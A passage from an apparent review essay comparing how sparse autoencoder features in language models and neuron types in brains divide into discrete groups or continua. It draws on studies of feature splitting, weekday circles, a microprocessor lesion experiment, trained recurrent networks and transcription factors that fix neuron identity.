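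By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with one with 768 features. On text where one of these new features was active, such as the phrase "make sure", the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, and the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The researchers trained eight SAEs on this layer, with up to 98,304 features, and the error was still falling slowly at the largest size, so the sizes alone give no obvious point at which to stop adding features.

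The larger SAE's other features resembled features that the smaller one already had, and some resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe any coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. With ten colours and ten shapes, the counts would be 20 and 100. A researcher who took the 100 features as a list of what the network represents would be counting combinations, much as labelling each neuron with both an e-type and an m-type gave 120 groups.

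To test whether real features are combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction using about four of its 2,304 meta-features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

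An SAE looks for a sparse breakdown of any vectors it receives, so the existence of these parts proves little. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Better evidence is that the meta-features resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-features with their closest matches from such an SAE and retrained just the encoder, the result was only slightly worse. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features and advise choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two models, and none of their SAEs had millions of features.

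### Curves, days and years

Splitting is easy to understand if the underlying property varies continuously. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 overlap in the orientations they cover, so a later layer could compute an orientation between two of them from their relative strengths. Because orientation is continuous, a layer with more units could divide the circle more finely. In 2024 Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the early layers of the same network and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family of units. It seems more likely that the SAE had room for more detectors along the same continuum than that it found new types.

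Language models also arrange some concepts in circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions. For each group, they reconstructed the activations using only that group's features and plotted the reconstructions on their principal components. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

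They wanted to exclude groups that look two-dimensional only because they contain two unrelated one-dimensional features. They called a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A circle does not separate in either way. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 means that the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are not independent. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how far they were from being reducible, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

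The researchers also tested whether the models use the circles. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a circle in the activations doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

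A circular feature that does not break down into simpler features can still have activations at only seven points. Engels and colleagues noticed that the activations for the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. When they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

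### Covering a circle with features

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a represented quantity varies smoothly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to approximate it with straight directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the number of features grew into the dozens. Each feature covered an arc of the circle, and larger SAEs used shorter arcs. Michaud et al. call this tiling.

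A small calculation shows why. Suppose that an SAE has $n$ decoder directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that it copies each point exactly using the two nearest directions. A point that lies on a direction needs one feature at strength 1. A point halfway between two directions 90 degrees apart needs both at 0.71, a total of 1.41. Averaged around the circle, the total strength is

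$$S(n) = \frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

and the sparsity penalty is $\lambda S(n)$.

| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Arc where each is active | Cosine between neighbours | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 90° | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 30° | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Each extra feature lowers the penalty a little, but none corresponds to a gap in the circle. Rotating all the directions by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so two training runs could produce lists of features that share no orientations.

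The SAE stops adding features to the circle when it can use them better elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues treat training as the allocation of a limited number of SAE features among the things that the activations contain. Say the circle is present on a fraction $p$ of activations, and a rarer property, with one direction and a strength of 1, is present on a fraction $q$. An SAE feature for the rarer property replaces an error of 1 with a penalty of $\lambda$, which saves $q(1-\lambda)$ on average. The circle should therefore get its $n$-th feature only if

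$$S(n-1) - S(n) > \frac{q}{p}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

A larger SAE already has features for the more common properties, so the properties competing for its last few features are rarer. The table gives the number of features on the circle for three penalties and three levels of competition.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Competing property 100 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer | 10,000 times rarer |
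|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 12 | 26 |

The circle is the same in all nine cases. A researcher who found 7 or 12 features on it might think of days or months, but the penalty and the size of the SAE determine the number. Similarly, when an algorithm divides a row of evenly linked cells into groups, the resolution parameter determines how many groups it finds.

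Michaud and colleagues worried that a common manifold could use up SAE features that would otherwise represent rarer properties. In one simulation, the most common item was a manifold on which extra features kept lowering the loss, and all the others were on-or-off properties. An SAE with 100 million features found only about 3 million of the properties. Real SAEs may not behave this way. When the researchers let the manifold's points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss stopped falling after about two features per dimension, or four for a circle.

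The encoder's threshold probably explains the difference. A feature that is active when its reading exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on each side of its direction at a radius of 1, but 63 degrees at a radius of 2 and nothing at 0.5. Four features without thresholds, arranged in two opposite pairs, reconstruct the points at any radius. The circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in radius because the activations differ in intensity, so the table may overstate how finely a real SAE would divide them. Michaud and colleagues left open how much tiling happens in practice. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few features had the close neighbours that fine tiling produces. In the SAE they examined, when the cosine between a feature and its neighbour was above 0.97, the neighbour was never active.

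### Manifolds in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared five SAE designs at several sizes and levels of sparsity. An SAE could represent a manifold compactly, with a fixed group of features that spans the few dimensions it occupies, or shatter it, with each feature active on its own small region. The SAEs they tested fell in between, in a pattern they call dilution. Many partly redundant features shared each manifold, and reconstruction kept improving as they included more features than the manifold had dimensions.

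Many features responded to a limited range of values, and their activation peaked and then faded on both sides, like the tuning curve of a neuron in the visual cortex. For calendar years, though, most SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A last-digit feature has no single place on the curve of years, so cutting the curve into segments would not give sensible groups. The closest relatives of a last-digit feature could be the other last-digit features or the decade features.

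It is also hard to tell which features share a manifold. Two features that cover different parts of a circle may never be active together, so a measure of joint activity can make them look unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues therefore borrowed the Ising model from physics. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

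The number $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct relation between two features, controlling for the others. With only two features and both $h$ values at zero, a coupling of 1 makes them 7.4 times as likely to agree as to disagree, and a coupling of −1 does the reverse. Features that span a manifold together have positive couplings, and features that divide it up have strongly negative ones. The researchers group features with strong couplings of either sign.

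They compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the probability that one feature is active given the other separated the three sets best. The cosine between decoder directions failed to separate them, although Engels and colleagues had found their circles by clustering on it. The first table suggests how both results can be right. With a cut-off of 0.5, eight features on a circle form a closed chain because neighbours have a cosine of 0.71. Four features on the same circle have cosines of zero or −1, so they form four separate groups. Clustering by direction can therefore miss a circle that the SAE represents with few features. The test was small, however, and the researchers had picked the features using known labels. Run without labels on a whole SAE, their method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political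 bias, and found a new one for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. They describe this kind of grouping as a workaround that is possible but unreliable.

### Seven days or a ring

All these methods start from SAE features. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, instead tested the weekday circle directly on activations, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Such a curve includes every point along it between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the model ever uses those points.

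Moving the activation along the curve in equal steps at layer 2 had little effect at layer 28 near each day and a large effect between days, so the model's response looked like a staircase. Earlier studies had found that small changes have little effect around activations that occur naturally. By this standard only the seven days look natural, and the regions of low sensitivity extended radially inwards and outwards from each day.

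Other researchers, including Bhalla and colleagues, had seen smooth changes in the model's output when they moved between days. Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output. The last layers turn an activation fairly directly into scores for the next word, so an activation halfway between two days gives scores about halfway between theirs, even if the model never produces such an activation. The sensitivity test also has a weakness, because part of the staircase came from the model's scores for the weekday names. When the researchers excluded those names, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear. They caution that nobody yet fully understands why natural activations have these flat surroundings.

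The researchers then looked for anything that might occupy the spaces between days, such as the time of day, which Engels and colleagues had suggested. In prompts that named a day and one of 22 clock times, early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the circle.

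Uncertainty was another possible source of activations lying between two days, but with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain. At an even split, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day firmly.

Finally, the researchers took 49,678 short passages of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations for each day typically lay 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average, and the averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. If the scatter is bell-shaped and equal in all directions, neighbouring days are just under 2 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the density of points would not dip between two equally common groups, so on this plot alone the days would look like a continuum.

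But each passage might shift all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues replaced the final word of each passage with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, which puts neighbouring days about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Seven clear clusters appeared, so the earlier continuum had come from the context. Xie and colleagues had a similar problem with neurons in the visual cortex, where the effects of darkness hid the cell types. The types became visible when the researchers separated the genes that respond to darkness from the genes that distinguish the types.

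These are good reasons to treat the weekdays as discrete in this model, but they are weaker evidence about other manifolds, because a weekday can only be one of seven words. The researchers say that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. The same tests on colour would show whether a model's representations fill a manifold when the concept is continuous.

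### The case for discrete features

The weekday example supports the view that many features are discrete and that splitting reveals a real hierarchy. In the simplest model that Michaud and colleagues consider, every property is either present or absent. An SAE with $N$ features then learns the $N$ most common properties, and a larger SAE adds rarer properties without dividing the earlier ones. The 657 new features that Leask and colleagues found fit this model. So does a case they cite in which a larger SAE had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

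Splits can also follow real divisions. For example, a word cannot begin with both a capital and a small L. In a simulation with four unrelated features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four exactly. Absorption appeared when they changed one feature so that it occurred only together with another. They suggest researchers might recover hierarchies from the mismatch that absorption leaves between a feature's encoder and decoder. If that works, absorption would be a sign of structure in the data as well as a defect in the SAE.

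Splitting alone is not good evidence for a hierarchy, however. Suppose a small SAE covers a circle with four directions and a larger one covers it with eight, placed 22.5 degrees to either side of the original four. Each old feature then has two close relatives in the larger SAE, each with a cosine of 0.92, which gives a tree of four parents and eight children. With 16 features, the tree gains another level. A researcher can tell this tree from the two kinds of L by looking at the activations near the split. Many activations on the circle lie halfway between the two children, but no word is halfway between capital and lower case.

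The hope for a final list also depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's entire computation consists of directions in activation space, each with one meaning that a person can understand by itself. If this is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions. But finding many such directions is only weak evidence that everything in the network works this way, and the circular features show that some concepts need more than one direction.

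"One meaning" is also hard to define. Dog could be a simple concept or a collection of breeds, and greyhound can be divided further. A large enough SAE could end up with a feature for every input it was trained on, in which case each feature would have a precise meaning but the full set of features would explain nothing. A network might also track an internal quantity, such as how many times it has repeated a step. The direction representing this quantity would have a clear role in the computation but no obvious meaning in terms of the text, so a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it would probably fail to understand it.

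Some knowledge in a network may not be represented by any direction. A chess program can move its knights legally because many small calculations together produce legal moves, without any part that represents the rule. Where a feature does exist, such as one for Arabic text, the network must first recognise the Arabic, and the feature only represents the result. If that recognition always needed further features, the explanation would never end, so the network must do some computation without them. A catalogue of features would leave out that computation, however well researchers grouped the features.

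## Tests on systems whose parts can all be inspected

The work on crab neurons showed how well clustering recovers types that physiologists already know. Testing whether types explain how a system works is harder. It requires a system that people already understand, such as an old computer chip, or one that they can take apart and rebuild, such as a small artificial network.

### Types inferred from wiring

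Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, described a program that infers types mainly from a wiring diagram. It assumes that each cell has exactly one type, and that the chance of a connection between two cells depends on their types and the distance between them. For a cell of type $m$ and a cell of type $n$ at distance $d$, the probability is

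$$p = p_{\min} + \frac{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}{1+\exp\big((d-\mu_{mn})/\lambda_{mn}\big)}$$

The program learns $\mu_{mn}$, the distance at which the connection probability is halfway between its limits, and $\lambda_{mn}$, which sets how gradually the probability falls with distance. With limits of 0.01 and 0.9, a $\mu$ of 30 micrometres and a $\lambda$ of 5, two cells 20 micrometres apart connect with a probability of 0.79, and two cells 40 micrometres apart with a probability of 0.12.

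The program, rather than the researcher, determines the number of types. Before it considers the wiring, the program gives each cell a higher chance of joining a type that already has many cells and a small chance of starting a new type. It then moves cells between types over many rounds, favouring arrangements that make the observed connections probable.

Jonas and Kording first tried the program on simulated wiring. When the simulated cells had discrete types, it found about the right number. An older method that ignored distance found too many, because it counted neighbourhoods of connected cells as types. When each cell belonged to several groups at once, the program created a type for nearly every combination of groups. When the cells varied continuously, it divided the continuum into discrete types and did poorly. Jonas and Kording still hoped for good results on real tissue because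 they expected cell types to be discrete, but this is disputed for much of the cortex.

They then used a connectome of 950 cells from a mouse retina, adding the depth of each cell body and of its synapses. After eight hours, the program had separated ganglion cells, bipolar cells and two broad kinds of amacrine cell. It found fewer types than the 71 that anatomists had listed. Its groups agreed best with the anatomists' when it had all the information, but the anatomists had relied on much of the same information, so some agreement was to be expected.

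The researchers also hid some of the connections and used the program to predict them. Given one pair of cells that connect and one pair that don't, it rated the connected pair as more likely to connect about 90 per cent of the time. Other methods did almost as well, including one whose groups were very different from the anatomists'. Predicting wiring well is therefore only weak evidence that a particular set of types is correct.

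A program grouped 279 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* using their chemical and electrical connections and their positions along the body. The groups roughly matched sensory neurons, motor neurons and the interneurons between them, but the program merged many of the finer classes that anatomists recognise.

### The same method on a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 is a processor that several home computers used in the 1970s and 1980s. It is made of transistors, tiny switches with three terminals. A signal at one terminal, the gate, controls whether current passes between the other two. Jonas and Kording chose a region containing three registers, which each store an eight-digit binary number. They gave the program each transistor's position and six tables of connections, one for each pairing of terminals.

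One of the resulting types contained clocked transistors, which hold a stored digit in step with the chip's clock. Two others contained transistors connected to ground, which mostly served as inverters, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Transistors in other types controlled the arithmetic unit and the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. A computer architect would recognise these roles, but the researchers needed the original circuit diagrams to name them. They had also picked a region with a known structure and adjusted the formula to suit the chip's layout.

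Registers probably suit this method because a register stores each of its eight bits in nearly the same circuit, so transistors in the same position in each copy have the same kind of connections. The retina also repeats its circuits across its surface. In the worm, only the motor neurons are spread out so regularly, which may be one reason the method found coarser groups there.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, returned to the chip with a broader set of neuroscience methods. They noted that the 3,510 transistors sorted into types were all physically the same. The analysis left out the chip's other 1,018 transistors, a second kind that only pull voltages up. So the types are roles in the circuit, which can be a real division even among identical parts.

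But the roles explain little about how the chip computes. A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from the registers to the arithmetic unit, stores the result and starts again. The types help to locate transistors that hold a digit, but they don't show that eight of these digits make up a number or that the next instruction will add it to another. Jonas and Kording concluded that the types left them far from understanding the processor.

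### Lesions and responses in the chip

A researcher can also group parts by what stops working when each one fails. Jonas and Kording simulated a chip starting the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
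| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Disabling some of the 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, so a researcher might call them Donkey Kong transistors. The effect is causal, and it recurs every time because the simulation involves no chance. But none of these transistors is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple component, such as an adding circuit, that one game needed before showing its first picture and the other two did not.

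The number of possible groups also depends on how many games are tested. Three games allow only eight patterns of failure, and a fourth would raise this to 16. The test puts the 1,560 transistors whose removal stops every game into one group, though they must include parts with very different jobs.

Grouping transistors by their responses was no better. The researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike and related the spike rate to the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors had tuning curves like those of visual neurons, although the five they showed had no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. When the researchers summarised all the activity in six patterns, they found some that tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but identifying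 them reveals little about what the processor calculates.

Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain, which is far noisier and whose neurons have many more inputs than transistors do. A processor is also an especially unfavourable case for the lesion test, because it can run any program, and most of what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall is in the program, not the transistors. Brains and trained networks have no such clean separation between program and hardware. Jonas and Kording suggested that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. The chip also has no counterpart to gene expression, so the study provides no evidence about t-types.

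### Clusters in networks trained on many tasks

In 2019 a group of neuroscientists lesioned groups of units in recurrent networks, in which units feed back onto one another so that activity can persist over time. They had trained the networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks involved separable operations, such as responding towards or away from a stimulus, remembering it during a delay, and deciding which of two stimuli was stronger. Each network had 256 recurrent units and received two kinds of stimulus, plus a separate input that indicated which task to do.

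The researchers described what each unit does by its task variance, which is the variance of its response across the stimuli of one task, with random noise removed. A unit that responds at 0.2 to one stimulus and 0.8 to another has a variance of 0.09. A unit that responds at 0.8 to both has a variance of zero, so this measure would miss a unit whose steady activity a task needs. The researchers divided each unit's 20 variances, one per task, by the largest and clustered the resulting lists. They chose the number of clusters that made the clusters most distinct, which was about 15.

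They then removed one cluster at a time. Removing one cluster mainly impaired the tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Two others mattered for decisions about one kind of stimulus each. The clusters therefore corresponded more to operations that several tasks share than to single tasks.

The clearest case involved two tasks in which both kinds of stimulus are present and the network must judge one and ignore the other. To compare a unit's part in tasks A and B, the researchers calculated

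$$\mathrm{FTV}(A,B) = \frac{TV(A)-TV(B)}{TV(A)+TV(B)}$$

where $TV$ is the task variance. Variances of 0.09 and 0.03 give 0.5, and a unit involved only in A scores 1. Most units scored close to 1, 0 or −1, which suggested one group for each task and a shared group. Without the units specific to the first task, the network failed that task but still did the others. Without the shared units, it did worse on all the decision tasks.

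The connections matched this grouping. The two specialised groups inhibited each other, and both excited the shared group. The input that signalled the second task also inhibited the units specific to the first. The researchers had defined the groups by their responses alone, so the lesions and connections were separate checks on the grouping. Networks trained from other starting points gave similar results. But units in the same cluster could have different connections because they preferred different stimuli, so clustering the units by their connections might have produced different groups.

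The researchers next trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and four strengths of a penalty on large activity. Among the networks that learned all 20 tasks, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest the clustering method allowed.

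The activation function made the largest difference to the number of clusters. With ReLU or a smoothed version called Softplus, more than 80 per cent of the networks had more than five clusters. With tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a version of tanh with negative values set to zero, about 80 per cent had only two. The method always reported at least two clusters, even in a network with no groups. Because both versions of tanh gave similar results, the difference seems to depend on whether the function levels off, not on whether it allows negative activity, though the researchers did not know why.

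Networks can learn these tasks with or without clear clusters of units. In the ReLU and Softplus networks, removing a cluster did specific damage, so the clusters were real parts of those networks.

The order of training also mattered. When the researchers taught easier versions of the tasks one after another, using a method that protects connections needed for earlier tasks, most units took part about equally in the two tasks that involve ignoring a stimulus. Recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys doing similar tasks also showed one broad peak instead of three. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (Pezon and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes circuit models whose collective activity is simple while the responses of single neurons range from orderly to fully random.

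A network without clusters of units may still have separable parts. In the 2019 networks, the change in activity between an immediate response and a delayed one was much the same whether the response was towards the stimulus or away from it. The network could also perform the task of responding away from the stimulus after a delay when the researchers added the inputs for two other tasks and subtracted the input for a third, much as one can get from "king" to "queen" with word vectors. This failed for tasks that required matching two stimuli. Replacing each unit's activity with a mixture of many units' activity would preserve these shared changes in activity but remove the clusters of units.

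### Rebuilding a network from random units

Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a task needs groups of units. In *Complementary roles of dimensionality and population structure in neural computations*, they rebuilt trained networks from randomly drawn units and checked which tasks the rebuilt networks could still perform.

They worked with networks whose connections follow a simple pattern. In a rank-one network of $N$ units, the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is $m_i n_j/N$, so unit $i$ needs only one number for how much it contributes to the collective activity, $n_i$, and one for how strongly that activity drives it, $m_i$. A network of higher rank adds together several such patterns, and can keep track of more quantities at once. The procedure has five steps:

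1. Train a network on a task, using the lowest rank that works.
2. List each unit's numbers, including its input and output weights. With one input and one output, a rank-one network has four numbers per unit, so each unit is a point in four dimensions.
3. Fit a single bell-shaped cloud to all the points.
4. Draw new units at random from the cloud, connect them by the same rule and test the new network without further training.
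5. If it fails, fit a mixture of two clouds, draw units from those and test again.

The rebuilt network keeps only the average relations between the numbers. A rank-one network of 1,000 units has a million connections, but a four-dimensional Gaussian distribution has only 14 parameters. If the rebuilt network still does the task, the rest of the structure was unnecessary.

In an early poster of this work, *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019) listed what four tasks need.

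| Task | What the network must do | Lowest rank | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dot motion | Add up noisy evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Decision that depends on context | Add up one kind of evidence and ignore another | 1 | 2 |
| Comparison of two quantities | Remember the first and compare it with the second | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison of two objects | Remember which of two objects came first and compare it with the second | 2 | 2 |

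The tasks that needed two populations were those in which an input's effect must depend on the context or on an earlier input. Dubreuil and colleagues explained this in terms of gain, the average slope of the units' activation functions, which determines how strongly the units pass on a change in their input. A strong context signal can push units onto a flat part of the function and lower their gain.

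In a simplified case, two stimuli have strengths $u_1$ and $u_2$, with positive values favouring a response to the right. If all the units belong to one population and weight the stimuli equally, their output is $g(u_1+u_2)$, and a change of context can alter only the shared gain $g$. With $u_1 = 0.2$ and $u_2 = -0.6$, the output is negative for any positive gain, so the network responds "left" even when the first stimulus is the relevant one. If there are two populations, each carrying one stimulus, the output is $g_1u_1+g_2u_2$. Gains of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.12, so the network correctly responds "right" when the first stimulus is relevant. Swapping the gains gives −0.52, so it correctly responds "left" when the second is relevant.

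A network can compare two quantities with a fixed weighted sum, because it can always subtract the second from the first. No fixed weighted sum works for two objects, A and B, because the effect of seeing A second has to reverse depending on whether A or B came first.

"Two populations" here means that one bell-shaped cloud is not enough, not that there is a gap between two groups of units. Two clouds can share the same centre and differ only in how the units' numbers are correlated, so a plot of the units may show a single mass. A more recent method avoids choosing a number of clouds. It fits a flexible distribution of connections and looks for the one that assumes least beyond what the recordings require. The nearest-neighbour angle test checks whether a single random cloud could account for recorded neurons, but it cannot show whether the circuit would work without the remaining structure.

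The two sets of experiments seem to conflict, because the 2019 tanh networks learned the context-dependent tasks without forming clear clusters. Their populations may have overlapped too much for clustering to find. Also, every tanh network that learned all 20 tasks had the same gated architecture, in which units multiply signals by adjustable factors, and these gates could serve the same function as separate gains. A solution can also be described without grouping units. Langdon and Engel, in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fitted small circuits of task variables to networks trained on a context-dependent task. They found that the representation of the context inhibited that of the irrelevant stimulus. In rats trained on such a task, neural activity differed considerably between animals that performed equally well.

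### Applying the tests to language models

Most large language models use activation functions that, like ReLU and Softplus, keep rising as their input grows, so clusters among their units would not be surprising and would be weak evidence that the models' abilities depend on them. Researchers could answer this question for the 20 tasks by training 256 small networks, but training hundreds of large language models with different designs would cost far more.

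The lesson of the chip experiment is easier to apply. Silencing a supernode or a group of units shows only whether it matters on the prompts tested. If silencing a group lowers the probability of "Austin" on questions about state capitals, the group may still do something more general that those questions need, as an adding circuit does for Donkey Kong. Silencing it on many unrelated prompts would help to show whether its role is specific to state capitals, and the choice of prompts would matter as much as the choice of games did.

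The resampling test does not transfer directly to language models. It relies on networks with low-rank connections and tasks with a clear score, whereas a language model has many layers and no complete list of tasks. Researchers could try a local version on a feature family by fitting a Gaussian distribution to its members' decoder directions, replacing each direction with a random draw, and checking whether the model's answers change. If the answers stayed the same, finer divisions within the family would be unnecessary for those prompts. For the weekday features, the answers would probably change, because a random draw would put the days in the wrong order. That would show that the answers depend on how the days are arranged, but the test alone could not distinguish seven separate groups from points on a continuous ring.

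## What produces types in brains and groups in networks

Researchers who know what makes a group of neurons alike can change that cause and see whether a neuron moves to another group. If its shape, wiring and gene expression all change together, the group is more than a statistical cluster. Geneticists have done this with some neurons in flies and worms. Families of features in artificial networks also have causes, but those causes work differently.

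### Genes that hold a neuron to its type

A terminal selector is a transcription factor that a neuron makes throughout its life and that switches on the genes particular to its type, such as those for its transmitter and receptors. Biologists developed the idea by studying the worm *C. elegans*. If it is right, changing one or two selectors should turn one type of neuron into another.

Özel, Skok Gibbs and colleagues tested this in the fly's optic lobes, the visual part of its brain, which have about 200 well-defined types of neuron (*Coordinated control of neuronal differentiation and wiring by sustained transcription factors*, 2022). They searched 174 clusters of neurons for transcription factors that stayed on at all six sampled stages, from the early pupa to the adult, and left out those that every neuron uses. Each cluster had its own combination of about ten, from a pool of 95.

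Four closely related types, Tm1, Tm2, Tm4 and Tm6, differ in the shape of their dendrites and in the layer where their axons end. They share most of their selectors, but only Tm1 has *Drgx*, only Tm2 has *pdm3* and only Tm6 has *SoxN*, while Tm4 has no unique selector. Removing *pdm3* from a Tm2 neuron should therefore turn it into a Tm4 neuron, and adding *pdm3* to a Tm4 neuron should turn it into a Tm2 neuron.

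When the researchers reduced *pdm3* in Tm2 neurons, 65 per cent of those they could still identify in adult flies had the shape of Tm4. They then forced Tm4 and Tm6 neurons to make *pdm3* and sequenced them. The converted cells differed from ordinary Tm2 neurons in the expression of 34 genes, with many of the differences apparently left over from their old identity. Ordinary Tm2 and Tm4 neurons differ in more than 700 genes.

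These were favourable cases, because the researchers had looked for types whose combinations differ by only one or two genes. Adding *pdm3* to Tm1 neurons, which have their own selector, worked less well. Some became similar to Tm2 but still differed from it in 160 genes, and others stayed close to Tm1.

Another experiment reduced a protein called Cut in Tm1 neurons. Tm2 neurons have little Cut because *pdm3* keeps its level down. The reduction sent Tm1 axons to the layer where Tm2 axons end but left the rest of the neurons' shape unchanged. A selector, by contrast, changes many properties at once, so it can explain why the properties of a type occur together.

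Proteins break down, so a neuron has to keep replacing its selectors. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* (Marques, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two types of neuron in the worm's tail, both of which need the selectors CFI-1 and EGL-5. Each factor increases the production of the other, and CFI-1 also increases its own. The researchers engineered worms that destroy CFI-1 when exposed to a plant hormone. After two days of exposure in adulthood, 26.8 per cent of the worms responded normally to a harsh touch near the tail. After five days without the hormone, 84.8 per cent did.

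Feedback of this kind can also create gaps between types. Suppose that a factor increases its own production, and let $x$ be its level in a cell:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{2.5\,x^2}{1+x^2} - x$$

The first term is production and the second is breakdown. They balance when $x$ is 0, 0.5 or 2, but the balance at 0.5 is unstable. A cell that starts at 0.4 falls to 0, and one that starts at 0.6 rises to 2. Cells spread evenly between 0 and 1 therefore end up in two groups with nothing between them. Without the feedback, each cell's level would follow its inputs, and a graded input would produce a continuum. This difference could explain how one brain contains both gaps and gradients, though separate experiments would be needed to test whether it explains the excitatory gradients of the mouse cortex.

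The equation also predicts that a cell whose level has fallen to 0 stays at 0. The worms recovered, so either some CFI-1 had survived in their neurons or another signal restarted its production.

Selectors appear to be widespread. Reilly, Tekieli and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread employment of conserved C. elegans homeobox genes in neuronal identity specification*, combined new and earlier experiments and counted 113 of the worm's 118 neuron classes that need a gene from the homeobox family to develop properly. This is a weaker result than conversion, because a neuron can lose some of its properties without becoming another type. In the fly's optic lobes, homeobox genes alone did not distinguish every type.

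Neurons can also share a property without sharing the selector that produces it. Several types of worm neuron release the transmitter GABA, but according to *A cellular and regulatory map of the GABAergic nervous system*, each type uses its own combination of regulators and no single factor switches GABA on in all of them. In flies, Treese, Chen and colleagues report in *Regulatory logic of neuronal differentiation in the Drosophila visual system* that different combinations of selectors often control the same gene through different stretches of DNA. Sorting neurons by transmitter would therefore give a useful group, but no single regulator could convert a cell into a member.

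### Lineage and birth order

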